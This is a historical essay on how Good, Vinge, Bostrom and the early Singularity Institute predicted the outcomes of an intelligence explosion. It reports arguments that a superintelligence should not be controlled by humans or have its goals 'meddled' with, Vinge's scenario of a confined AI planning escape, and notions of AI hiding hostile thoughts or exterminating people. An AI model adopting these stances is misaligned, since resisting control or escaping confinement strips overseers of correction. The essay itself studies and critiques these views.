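# How early AI safety organisations described the expected outcomes of an intelligence explosion

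## What was predicted, and who was predicting it?

An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that some writers expect once machines can design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. From the mid-1990s, a few writers and small organisations considered it likely within a few decades and argued about what would happen to humanity afterwards. Their answers ranged from immortality to extinction, and some gave both, at different dates or under different conditions.

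The organisation at the centre of this history began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. On its website, MIRI gives its founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", and on the same page it now warns that "the default outcome is human extinction". Whether this is the complete reversal it appears to be depends on what the founders originally predicted, much of which they took from two older authors.

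### Good's argument

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people would at some stage "have to expect the machines to take control", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser (2012). Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, later proposed a mechanism by which this could happen. He set it out most fully in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the central passage, along with Good's note that the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963.

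Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person, and could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

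The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when the usual method of making human brains is so much easier. Barrat quotes Good's reply in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good agreed that a merely average machine would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the price, so on this view machines would not stop at human level.

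Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument shows only that each machine can design a better one, not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on by halves. Every machine improves on its designer, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. For an explosion, the improvements have to stay large enough, and come fast enough, to compound. Later disputes about speed concern the size and timing of these improvements, which Good's argument left open.

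Good's condition about docility requires the machine to be willing to explain how to control it, not that people learn how before they switch it on. The machine therefore has to cooperate before people know how to secure it. Good (1959) had been blunter six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He wrote that the explosion might bring "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled matters, and advised giving them "the aim of serving human beings". He was already suggesting that the machines' goals would decide between the two outcomes.

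Good seems to have grown gloomier with age. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, and Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's long-time assistant. Writing in the third person, Good quotes the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and suspects that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This is direct evidence of Good's view, even though the lines are playful, he never published them, and Barrat's book argues that such machines are dangerous.

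### Vinge's deadline

Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, set a later date and gave the event its lasting name, the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so, people might merge so closely with their machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. The first three routes depended on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on how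 steadily hardware had improved up to then.

Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a point past which existing models of the world fail. He traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have meant the ordinary acceleration of technology, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. The Singularity Institute followed Vinge and, in its early usage, defined the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Others, especially the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast exponential progress, stayed closer to von Neumann's meaning. At the start of his analysis in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers observed that people now often use the word for the intelligence explosion itself. A Singularity in the Institute's sense could happen without an intelligence explosion, for example if biologists produced a few people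 much cleverer than anyone alive, but those people found no quick way to produce still cleverer ones.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. Some scientists suspected that single neurons compute far more than others believed. If so, the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress would level off before the Singularity. But he thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

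Vinge did not expect anyone to keep a superhuman machine confined. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their output safely. In response, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have ten years to plan an escape in about five minutes of the jailers' time. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the less restricted ones.

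Vinge described the prospect as "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening. Given how people treat animals, he thought a superior mind might keep human-like minds as specialised components. In the abstract he asked "can events be guided so that we may survive?", and his answer was a guarded yes. People would set off the explosion and could choose its initial conditions, much as a small push starts an avalanche, though he conceded that nobody might know which push was the right one.

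Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he could not convince himself that it would. He wrote that enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from predators. The closing pages of a slightly different version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), describe a best case in which humans become their own successors, those who stay as they are are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. Even this alarmed Vinge, because a mind that keeps growing forever may have little fellow-feeling for the person it used to be. He decided that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil".

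### The people who took it up

The Extropians were the first organised audience for these ideas. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians, with Max More, a thirty-year-old from Bristol, as prime mover. Their name comes from "extropy", a coined word that More (1998) defined in *The Extropian Principles* as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. They wanted to live longer, enhance their minds and expand into space, and they generally expected technology to make this possible. Most of the serious argument took place on their mailing list, which started in 1991 or 1992. According to the reference site doc.surf, its members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

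Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 (date from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The institute was a small charity that planned to build the decisive AI itself. Its supporters called themselves Singularitarians, meaning people who work to bring about or shape the Singularity rather than just predict it.

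Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. It was an academic centre that studied AI alongside other subjects, including pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Their common theme was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom was interested in machine intelligence before he founded the institute. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, close to the latest date Vinge gave. In this literature, superintelligence means a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

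These groups shared members, reading and a mailing list. When two of them agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

### Four questions in one

Ask any of these people whether the Singularity would be good or bad, and the answer could concern any of four things.

The default outcome is what a person expects if someone builds superintelligence without special effort to make it safe. The conditional outcome is what they expect if a stated condition holds, most often that researchers solve the safety problem first. The overall forecast is the chance of a good result across all cases, weighted by how likely each one is. Whether to hasten or delay superintelligence is a question about what to do, and none of the other three answers is enough on its own to decide it.

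An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Ada thinks there is a 10% chance of a good result by default and an 80% chance if researchers solve safety first. The second figure is below 100% because someone might still misuse the machine or ignore the solution. She gives researchers a 30% chance of solving safety, so her overall forecast is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%, or 31%. Ben and Cleo start with different numbers.

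| | Good result by default | Good result if safety is solved | Chance of solving safety | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 80% | 30% | 31% |
| Ben | 30% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Cleo | 10% | 80% | 90% | 73% |

Ada and Ben report the same overall forecast but disagree about nearly all the assumptions behind it. Each extra percentage point on the chance of solving safety adds 0.7 points to Ada's forecast but only 0.1 to Ben's, so Ben could reasonably spend his money elsewhere. Cleo agrees with Ada about what superintelligence would do whether or not safety is solved, but she sounds like an optimist and Ada like a pessimist because Cleo has more confidence in the researchers. If that confidence fell to Ada's 30%, Cleo would sound like a pessimist too, without having changed her view of the machines.

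Suppose a ten-year delay would raise the chance of solving safety from 30% to 40%, and so raise Ada's forecast from 31% to 38%. Some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, might end civilisation during the delay. If she puts that chance at 5%, her forecast with a delay is about 36%, which is still above 31%, so she should favour waiting. If she puts it at 30%, the forecast drops to about 27%, and she should hurry. The two policies are equally good when the risk is roughly 18%. A person can therefore think the default outcome is terrible and still want superintelligence soon.

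Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that humanity must build the machine early to survive. It later describes an outcome that depends on the machine being docile. Good gave no default outcome and no overall forecast, so it is a mistake to call the paper a prediction of paradise. Vinge did describe a default outcome, a grim one. He thought delay was hopeless, so he saw only the initial conditions as open to influence. He gave a range of dates for the arrival of superhuman intelligence but no probability that humanity would survive it.

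The Singularity Institute wrote in an introduction to its work that predicting whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly was not its job, since nobody could usefully intervene in a predetermined outcome. That reasonably explains why an organisation might act without a forecast, but it also means that readers who want the staff's estimates of the odds have to look in less official sources.

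### What evidence survives

Mailing lists are the closest source to conversation. The posts are dated, and the writers faced informed critics and often conceded points that they would have left out of a brochure. This makes the lists the best source for a person's considered view, meaning what someone believed when writing at length or to colleagues who knew the subject. But the surviving records are incomplete. More (1996) told a subscriber that the Extropians' list had no archive for its first five years and that a current one had begun only weeks before. When Yudkowsky later protested at the apparent loss of old posts, More replied that he had practically all of them himself, but other people can read those copies only if he shares them. A reader commenting on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post, pointed to another gap of about a year and a half between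 the older public archive and its successor. Because of these gaps, finding no worry about AI in posts from 1993 would be only weak evidence that nobody on the list was worried.

A post to a mailing list is not always candid, either. *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was publicity sent to likely donors on the Extropians' list, announcing that the Institute could now take tax-deductible donations.

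Archived web pages show what an organisation told the public on a given day, though not whether its staff believed it. They matter here because Yudkowsky constantly revised his essays, and an archived copy preserves wording that later revisions replaced. The *Timeline* records that on 1 September 2000 he marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from that January, as obsolete. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old websites, first captured the Institute's site on 14 September, seven weeks after the founding.

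Charities in the United States also file an annual tax return, Form 990, on which they state their main purpose. The statement is official and short, with no replies to objections, and it is useful for tracking changes from year to year.

Memoirs and official histories can supply motives, which the other documents often lack, but their weakness is that they were written with knowledge of how things turned out. In a recollection published by Roots of Progress, Max More stresses how many ideas "considered advanced and prophetic today" the Extropians had discussed early on; he is unlikely to dwell on the ones that now look mistaken. In its own history, MIRI writes that Yudkowsky "realized" between 2000 and 2003 that there would be a problem in aligning AI with human values, a word that implies the later view is correct.

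Sources differ on the Institute's founding purpose. According to the *Timeline*, the tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave it as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals remain good for humanity as it improves itself. MIRI now describes the founding goal in terms of accelerating progress and doesn't mention friendliness. Open Philanthropy, explaining a grant to MIRI many years later, described the original mission as to "help humanity prepare". Of these, the tax filings are most likely to be contemporary, but a charity files Form 990 after the year has ended, so even their wording may be later than July 2000. Yudkowsky's writing from before and during that summer is better evidence of what he wanted.

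## Why did the Singularity Institute's founder first want the Singularity as fast as possible?

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he first gave his reasons in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a post to the Extropians' list on 18 November. In it he advertised two new web pages, which he recommended to every human on the planet. On one page he explained how to enhance the human mind with existing technology. On the other, "Staring into the Singularity", he argued that people cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves, so it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity. He instead offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

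In the essay, Yudkowsky writes that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are" and disclaims responsibility for any problems that come after. He also calls reaching the Singularity quickly "the temporary definition of Good". Damien Broderick quoted these passages in *The Spike*, his book about the Singularity, and Mindplex's review *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) repeats them. Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, so this wording may be later than the announcement, but the slogan dates from 1996.

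It is odd to be sure that the Singularity should come soon if nobody can know what comes after it. Bostrom raised this difficulty in Robin Hanson's 1998 collection of comments on Vinge's Singularity. He wrote that anyone who really believed the future beyond that point to be unknowable would have no reason to try to make it turn out well, since they could not foresee the effects of their actions. The same applies to trying to make the Singularity happen sooner. Yudkowsky needed a reason to think the Singularity good that did not depend on predicting what would follow it, and he believed he had one.

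### The moral argument

Yudkowsky explained his reasoning on 3 December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", after a subscriber writing as Twirlip asked how he could be so sure of himself. His reply starts from ordinary goals, such as crossing a room to fetch a tissue so that one's nose will stop itching. Evolution made itching unpleasant without any justification, so the chain of reasons ends there. Yudkowsky thought there might also be a goal that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. He compared it to a First Cause and expected it to hold for every mind.

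He had not found this goal, but he argued that any mind that questions all its goals will look for it, and that a far smarter mind is more likely to find it. He concluded that the best thing to do until it is found is to build the smarter mind, which is why he called building it an "interim" goal.

Yudkowsky also addressed what the Powers, Vinge's word for superintelligent beings in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, would do to people. He wrote that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it, and that if human lives have none, then ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He expected that they do have meaning, and assured Twirlip that the Powers would be ethical and would not "knock us off".

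In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless, but said that this possibility cancels out of any decision about where to put one's effort. If there is a 40% chance that nothing matters, every plan is worth zero in that case, so the ranking of the plans depends entirely on the other 60%. The ranking would be the same if the chance were 99%. The argument for speed therefore requires only some chance that values are real, plus the belief that a superintelligence would find them and act on them.

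Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the case in which people care about things, and have good reason to, even though no fact about the universe obliges every mind to care about them. Extinction would then be a loss to everyone who would rather live, and that loss would not cancel out of the calculation. In his contribution to Hanson's collection, Yudkowsky conceded that if morality is arbitrary and depends on the observer, he "could be suicidally wrong", though he thought immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He set the possibility aside because his decision procedure put rational goals, even hypothetical ones, ahead of arbitrary ones. Someone who does not choose to decide this way has no reason to stake their life on that procedure.

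Yudkowsky gave up the more optimistic half of the argument within two years. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had got "large chunks" of his essay wrong. He had been sure that ethical Powers would let him survive and upgrade him, but he now found it suspicious how well this suited his own wishes. He still believed that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out their taking people apart, because efficiency might require it.

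By September 1998, he no longer predicted that humanity would survive, but he still wanted the Singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that every earlier generation had died and that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in delaying. His dedication was "fairly unaffected" by the odds of the various outcomes, anywhere from 0% to 90%.

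### "Us or Them"

The most notorious statement of this attitude dates from the same year. In April 2001 Wired quoted Yudkowsky as siding with "Them" if it ever came down to "Us or Them". He had written the words for Hanson's collection, where his comment opens with a warning that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He says he does not know whether Singularities "upgrade mortal races, or disassemble us for spare atoms". He will balance the interests of the two sides while he can, but will choose the Singularity if he has to.

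Wired left out the sentence about balancing interests, which made Yudkowsky sound readier to give people up than he was. The full passage concerns what he would do if he could not serve both sides. He does not predict in either version that the choice will arise. But the shortened quotation still reflects his ranking, which he defends in the rest of the comment.

Yudkowsky argues that the Singularity is a good thing. If someone has a rational argument against it, he says, the superintelligences will think of that argument too, and they will stop if the Singularity turns out to be evil. If they exterminate you, he says, they will have reasons so compelling that you would agree with them if you were as intelligent as they are. No human objection can count against this argument, because he assumes that the machines will already have accepted any sound objection. He also assumes that the machines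 will act on sound reasons, which is the point in dispute.

He also opposed giving the machine goals chosen by humans, on safety grounds. He argued that if programmers impose the goal "serve humans", its meaning can drift until "humans" includes robots or "serve" means exterminate, and the machine will still pursue it. If every goal has to rest on the machine's own reasoning, an error in that reasoning invalidates the goals that depend on it, and the machine becomes inert. He derived a "Prime Directive" from this, never to lie to an AI and never to control it except with truthful logic.

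The worry about drifting meanings was justified, but the remedy works only if mistakes make the machine stop, and faulty reasoning can just as easily lead to a confident conclusion. The machine could also do harm without making a mistake. Until it discovers the ultimate good, its interim goal is to become more intelligent, which requires matter. Yudkowsky himself imagined a last sunrise "before the Earth and Sun are reshaped into computing elements". A machine that did this first might learn only afterwards that the people had been valuable.

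### What a superintelligence would want

Bostrom made the opposite assumption about motives. In the same collection, he called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will revolt against its purpose and adopt a worthier one. He thought that this describes, at most, how humans behave. A superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values, and it might want only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

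Bostrom did not expect this to happen. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine, and thought that only a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values its creators had not intended. Even so, the disagreement mattered a great deal, because if Bostrom was right, the future depended on which values the builders put in, whereas Yudkowsky thought that none of those values would last.

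Yudkowsky began *Singularity Analysis* as a response to the collection. He rated superintelligences with arbitrary goals "very slightly plausible" and warned that nobody should try to make one. He argued that a seed AI, which starts below human level but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, can re-examine its goals at each redesign. Goals with reasons behind them survive because the reasons remain, but if an arbitrary goal fades at any stage, nothing brings it back. He gave an 85% chance that, at least for seed AIs that humans could design, there is some point past which goals with reasons behind them are certain to prevail over arbitrary ones. Even if there was no such point, he thought it nearly certain that they would prevail in practice.

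His evidence was that unusually intelligent people have often replaced the goals evolution gave them. He said he would not hesitate to lose his own arbitrary goals, and he had little patience with futurists who expected to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity.

Yudkowsky's argument treats a goal as though it were a belief. A smarter mind will notice sooner when evidence contradicts a belief, but no evidence counts against wanting park benches, because wanting them is not a claim about the world. People who give up an inherited drive usually do so for something else they care about, and a machine that cared only about benches would have nothing else. The argument also requires that, as Yudkowsky put it, "questions of morality are questions of truth". Even if they are, a machine might learn the moral truth without being motivated by it.

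Nor did he know what the logical goals would turn out to be. He reduced humanity's fate to three questions:

- Do superintelligences still need to be efficient, or need atoms for anything?
- Do they consider humans valuable?
- If they do, would they upgrade humans by force?

Everyone dies if the machines need atoms and place no value on humans. In the other cases, people become superintelligences or live on as humans, perhaps in a simulated world, or the machines leave them alone. The founder saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and the arguments changed monthly. After considering the issues fully, he concluded that he did not have "the vaguest idea", and said he did not need one because he had his interim goal.

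### The race with nanotechnology

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that all this was "a supplement" to a more basic and practical argument, which was that "we're dead meat" unless some kind of transhuman intelligence appeared very soon. His words survive in a reply by a subscriber named den Otter, who quoted them on 25 March to disagree with them.

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology in the strong sense that Drexler had made popular, machines that assemble things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. An accident might release "grey goo", self-copying devices that consume everything around them, but he considered a war fought with nanotechnology far more likely and far more deadly. In the March message he gave dates for the war and for two ways of reaching superintelligence before it. One was a seed AI of his own design, which he called Elisson. The other was for a human to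 become the first Power using extremely advanced nanotechnology.

| | Earliest or most optimistic date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological war | 2003 | before 2015 |
| Seed AI | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 |

In both columns, the war comes before the AI. The AI could come first only if its builders were well ahead of the realistic schedule or the war came late. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less.

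"Making it" is ambiguous. In another message that day he described the Powers' treatment of humanity as "a fifty-fifty coinflip". If "making it" means reaching the Singularity, the two figures together give people at most a 15% chance of a good outcome. If it means also surviving the Singularity, he must have thought the chance of reaching it could be as high as 60%, which is hard to reconcile with his dates. The 15% figure looks closer to what he believed. He added that the coin flip was still worth about ten times as much as all the other happy outcomes combined. At those odds, he was hurrying at least as much out of fear as out of hope.

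The novelist David Brin shared the fear. In Hanson's collection, he thought a singularity highly likely, partly because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". The means of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, and he thought only rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save people from them.

Yudkowsky (1999) set out a plan based on this fear in *The Plan to Singularity*, drafted in 1999 and published in January 2000. He estimated when each technology would arrive if research continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, and recent breakthroughs and investments had led him to move the halfway point from 2012 to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. On these estimates, AI would come about ten years after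 nanotechnology and uploading about thirty, both too late.

He therefore proposed to change the dates through a dedicated effort that would aim to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He stressed that these were deadlines, not the most likely dates. He had made the same point in 1998 about his "Singularity 2005" T-shirts. By 2005 he hoped to have at least one transhuman mind powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe.

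In case nanotechnology arrived before AI, he suggested survival stations in space, so that a few people would live to try again. He also wanted someone to design a cruder AI in advance, ready to run on the first nanocomputers. He thought even a nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity, but might set civilisation back ten or fifty years. The survivors would then face the same race between nanotechnology and AI.

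Yudkowsky also described how to compare plans by listing the possible futures, estimating how each plan changes their probabilities, and weighting those probabilities by the value of each future. In his example, one action leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to a Singularity with 50%, while another leads to them with 20% and 45%. He does not assign values to the futures. If a Singularity is worth 1 and every other future 0, the first action is better. If nanowar is instead worth −1, because some of the remaining futures leave people a second chance, the second action is better, with an expected value of 0.25 compared with 0.20 for the first.

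Either way, the calculation treats "Singularity" as a single outcome with a single value, and it no longer includes the coin flip of March 1999. As an illustration, Yudkowsky's definition of failure has the same gap. He defined failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so permanently prevents a Singularity. He added that a war that killed billions of people would probably be a partial failure. A superintelligence that killed everyone would not meet the main definition, because the superintelligence would survive.

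### The case for waiting

Den Otter agreed that nanotechnology was dangerous but thought Yudkowsky was wrong to consider it a greater threat than a Power. He called nanotechnological weapons "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", while a Power would be like a god among monkeys. He wanted people to escape to space, perhaps to Mars, keep working on uploading, and accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity. He thought the only acceptable Singularity was one in which you became the Power yourself, because you would be at the mercy of any other Power.

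Yudkowsky answered a few hours later. He called the Mars plan impractical and put its chance of success at effectively zero. He argued that if everyone followed den Otter's advice, they would all sabotage one another, and any one person's prior chance of winning would be one in six billion. He saw the choice as one between a Power, which might be benevolent, and "ravenous goo", which would certainly eat people. He concluded that people had a better chance of getting what they wanted if they built an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

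This deals with den Otter's selfish case for delay, but a less selfish case is harder to answer. On the above reading of the March figures, hurrying offered about a 15% chance of a good outcome. The chance from waiting for uploading was the chance of surviving until 2040 multiplied by the chance of a good result then. Yudkowsky thought survival very unlikely. He also thought waiting would not improve the result, because if AI-based Powers were hostile, human-based ones almost certainly would be too. If he was wrong on both counts, and humanity had, say, a 40% chance of reaching 2040 and an 80% chance of a good result once there, waiting would offer a 32% chance of a good outcome, about twice the chance from hurrying.

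He was wrong at least about when the weapons would arrive. No nanotechnological war came before 2015, and the nanotechnology he feared had not arrived by 2020, the end of his 95% confidence range. His whole case for haste depended on those dates, and he had acted on them with very little margin for error. The mistake in timing does not prove that his fear was foolish in 1999.

The race also required a seed AI to become powerful soon after it started running. In Hanson's collection, More had argued that a superintelligence would need money, cooperation and time for physical work, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Good had left open whether intelligence would compound, and Hanson doubted that it would at all, because whoever improves a mind makes the easiest improvements first and later ones get harder.

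Yudkowsky replied to More in *Singularity Analysis*. A more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. This process runs away if each gain leads to another at least as large, and stalls if the gains shrink towards nothing. He expected a stall somewhere below human level, at the stage where the AI has to understand its own architecture, and then a sudden jump far past human ability. But he conceded more than once that More could be right, and that an AI might get stuck at human level for as long as ten years. If an AI finished in 2010 had been stuck that long, the delay would have cancelled everything his plan was meant to gain.

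He worried more about people interfering. In the *Plan* he described a "nightmare scenario" in which the seed AI is nearly ready and the Institute's board of directors loses its nerve. The directors might demand unworkable rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, or stop all AI research and turn to uploading. He wanted the engineers to make such decisions, and he listed "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks that a mature organisation has to take. He believed the machine would find the right goals by itself, so human interference could only hinder it.

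In January 2000 den Otter argued that without hard data one must assume a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky accepted the figure, replying "That's good enough for me!", although a lack of data does not imply 50%. If each of his own three questions is a coin toss, the chance of extinction is one in four. He repeated his argument that without Powers there would be a nanowar, and that uploading would come too late, whereas an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was developing.

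Yudkowsky now listed as a hopeful possibility that there is no objective morality and people can program Powers however they like, which he had nearly ruled out in 1998. But in that case, as Bostrom had said, the builders' choices decide what happens to everyone, and Yudkowsky had already explained how an instruction as simple as "serve humans" could end in extermination. Learning to give better instructions would take time, and he had left none for it in his schedule. He later rejected both the moral argument and the policy of speed at almost any risk.

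## What convinced Yudkowsky that the default outcome would be bad?

Yudkowsky "dramatically changed his mind", according to Watkins (2025) in the New Statesman essay *The guru of the AI apocalypse*. By Yudkowsky's own account, the change took about three years, and he resisted it for most of that time. He described it in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008, which Yudkowsky and Ruby list on the page *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*.

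The posts are the fullest account available, but Yudkowsky wrote them about himself, years afterwards, to teach his readers to reason better. He also declined to check them against his old writings, saying in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that rereading those would be "too much pain" and that he does not trust his own reconstruction. Several of the copies now online call the Institute by its later name, MIRI, so someone has revised the wording since. A book-length document from 2001 survives for comparison.

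### A doubt about a donor

In 2000 Yudkowsky still relied on his argument that he could ignore the case in which life has no meaning. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he came back to that case and thought that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless.

People would have a reason to oppose Yudkowsky's project and support a rival that promised to respect their wishes, even if he answered that, if nothing is right, respecting wishes isn't right either. This contradicted his earlier view that nobody could have a justified conflict of interest over the Singularity. Brian Atkins was paying for the Institute and would presumably prefer not to die, and Yudkowsky did not want to take money for something that Atkins might regret.

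He therefore began to design a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not find goals by pure logic. He considered this a minor repair, but he later thought it mattered because it made him work on how to write a moral goal into a program. He had had an excuse to avoid that work as long as he expected the machine to discover the good by itself.

### What the Institute feared in 2001

The repair grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the Institute published that June. Yudkowsky wrote that "the future of humanity" was at stake.

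Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to plan for bad conditions, and he used a toll bridge as an illustration. A cautious forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. A cautious AI designer should therefore assume that the machine will reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it will have its own nanotechnology, that it could hide hostile thoughts, and that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes. The designers would have to get it right the first time. Yudkowsky also thought the machine would most likely reach superintelligence that quickly.

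Yudkowsky considered programmer error "nearly certain", so he looked for a design that could recover from it. If a programmer tells the machine that an action is good and the machine stores this as a definition, it will keep any mistake the programmer made. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to treat the statement as evidence about something outside itself, which the programmers were trying to describe and might have got wrong. The machine would then have a reason to look for their errors and correct them. He thought this willingness to learn was the part of the problem unique to Friendly AI. With it, greater intelligence would help, because the machine would use that intelligence to understand what people meant.

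Under another safeguard, "controlled ascent", the machine counts the improvements it makes to itself while no programmers are watching. Up to 50,000, it gives each further step of growth a value of, say, +1,000. After that the value drops to −100, so the machine stops seeking growth and calls the programmers. If the count still passes 51,000, the value drops to −10,000 and the machine suspends itself until they arrive. Yudkowsky agreed that this works only while the machine accepts those values: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

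Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take little extra work. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one. He hoped to be able to say afterwards "that the issue was never in doubt". He made an exception for a world where computing power became extremely plentiful, because people could then produce an AI by simulated evolution, and most of the programmers' effort would go into Friendliness. In that case, he thought humanity might survive a race between ten leading projects, but not between a hundred.

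Success might lead to what Yudkowsky called the Sysop Scenario, in which a Friendly superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and makes it physically impossible to harm anyone without their consent. People could upload themselves and each receive a six-billionth of the solar system, or stay on Earth.

In the glossary, Yudkowsky counts as unFriendly any AI "not designed using Friendly AI design principles", and elsewhere he writes that most forms of unFriendly AI would abruptly end Earth-originating intelligent life. Together, these passages already describe a bad default outcome. But in 2001 he also expected a splendid outcome if programmers made AI Friendly, and he was very confident that they could.

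Much of the document concerns people who fear AI for the wrong reasons. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness and the abuse of power are complicated products of evolution and will not appear in a program by accident. This is a good answer to films about robot rebellions, but kindness is a complicated product of evolution too. Yudkowsky partly recognised this, since he described his own altruism as something he wanted to transfer into AIs. That view comes close to implying that a machine will not care about people unless someone manages the transfer.

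His views on policy hardly changed. He opposed regulation because he expected legislators to enforce appealing rules that would not work, and he thought that if some countries gave up AI, others would continue developing it. He also thought that computing power would grow during any delay, making AI easier to build but no easier to build safely.

To show how people misjudge such choices, he compared two plans. The first has an alleged 5% chance of avoiding existential risk entirely, but otherwise carries a 90% risk. The second carries a 20% risk. People may prefer the first because only it offers hope of complete safety, although its overall risk is 85.5%. The comparison is correct, but it favours building a Friendly AI quickly only if that plan resembles the second, and he had no way to know that it did.

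### Defending the old plan

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a less flattering account of the same year. In it, Yudkowsky says Friendly AI was a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having a fallback allowed him to doubt his original theory. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%, without ever having to admit one large mistake.

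He later thought this gradual retreat had done harm. Before 2000, he had wanted to get any superintelligence by any method, preferably through a new Manhattan Project that tried every method at once. He came to believe that when he saw AI could be dangerous, he should have rethought everything that rested on the opposite assumption. He had given up the idea of an open-source project in which programs modified themselves more or less at random, but he had still favoured openness over secrecy and still wanted to start programming as soon as the Institute could afford it.

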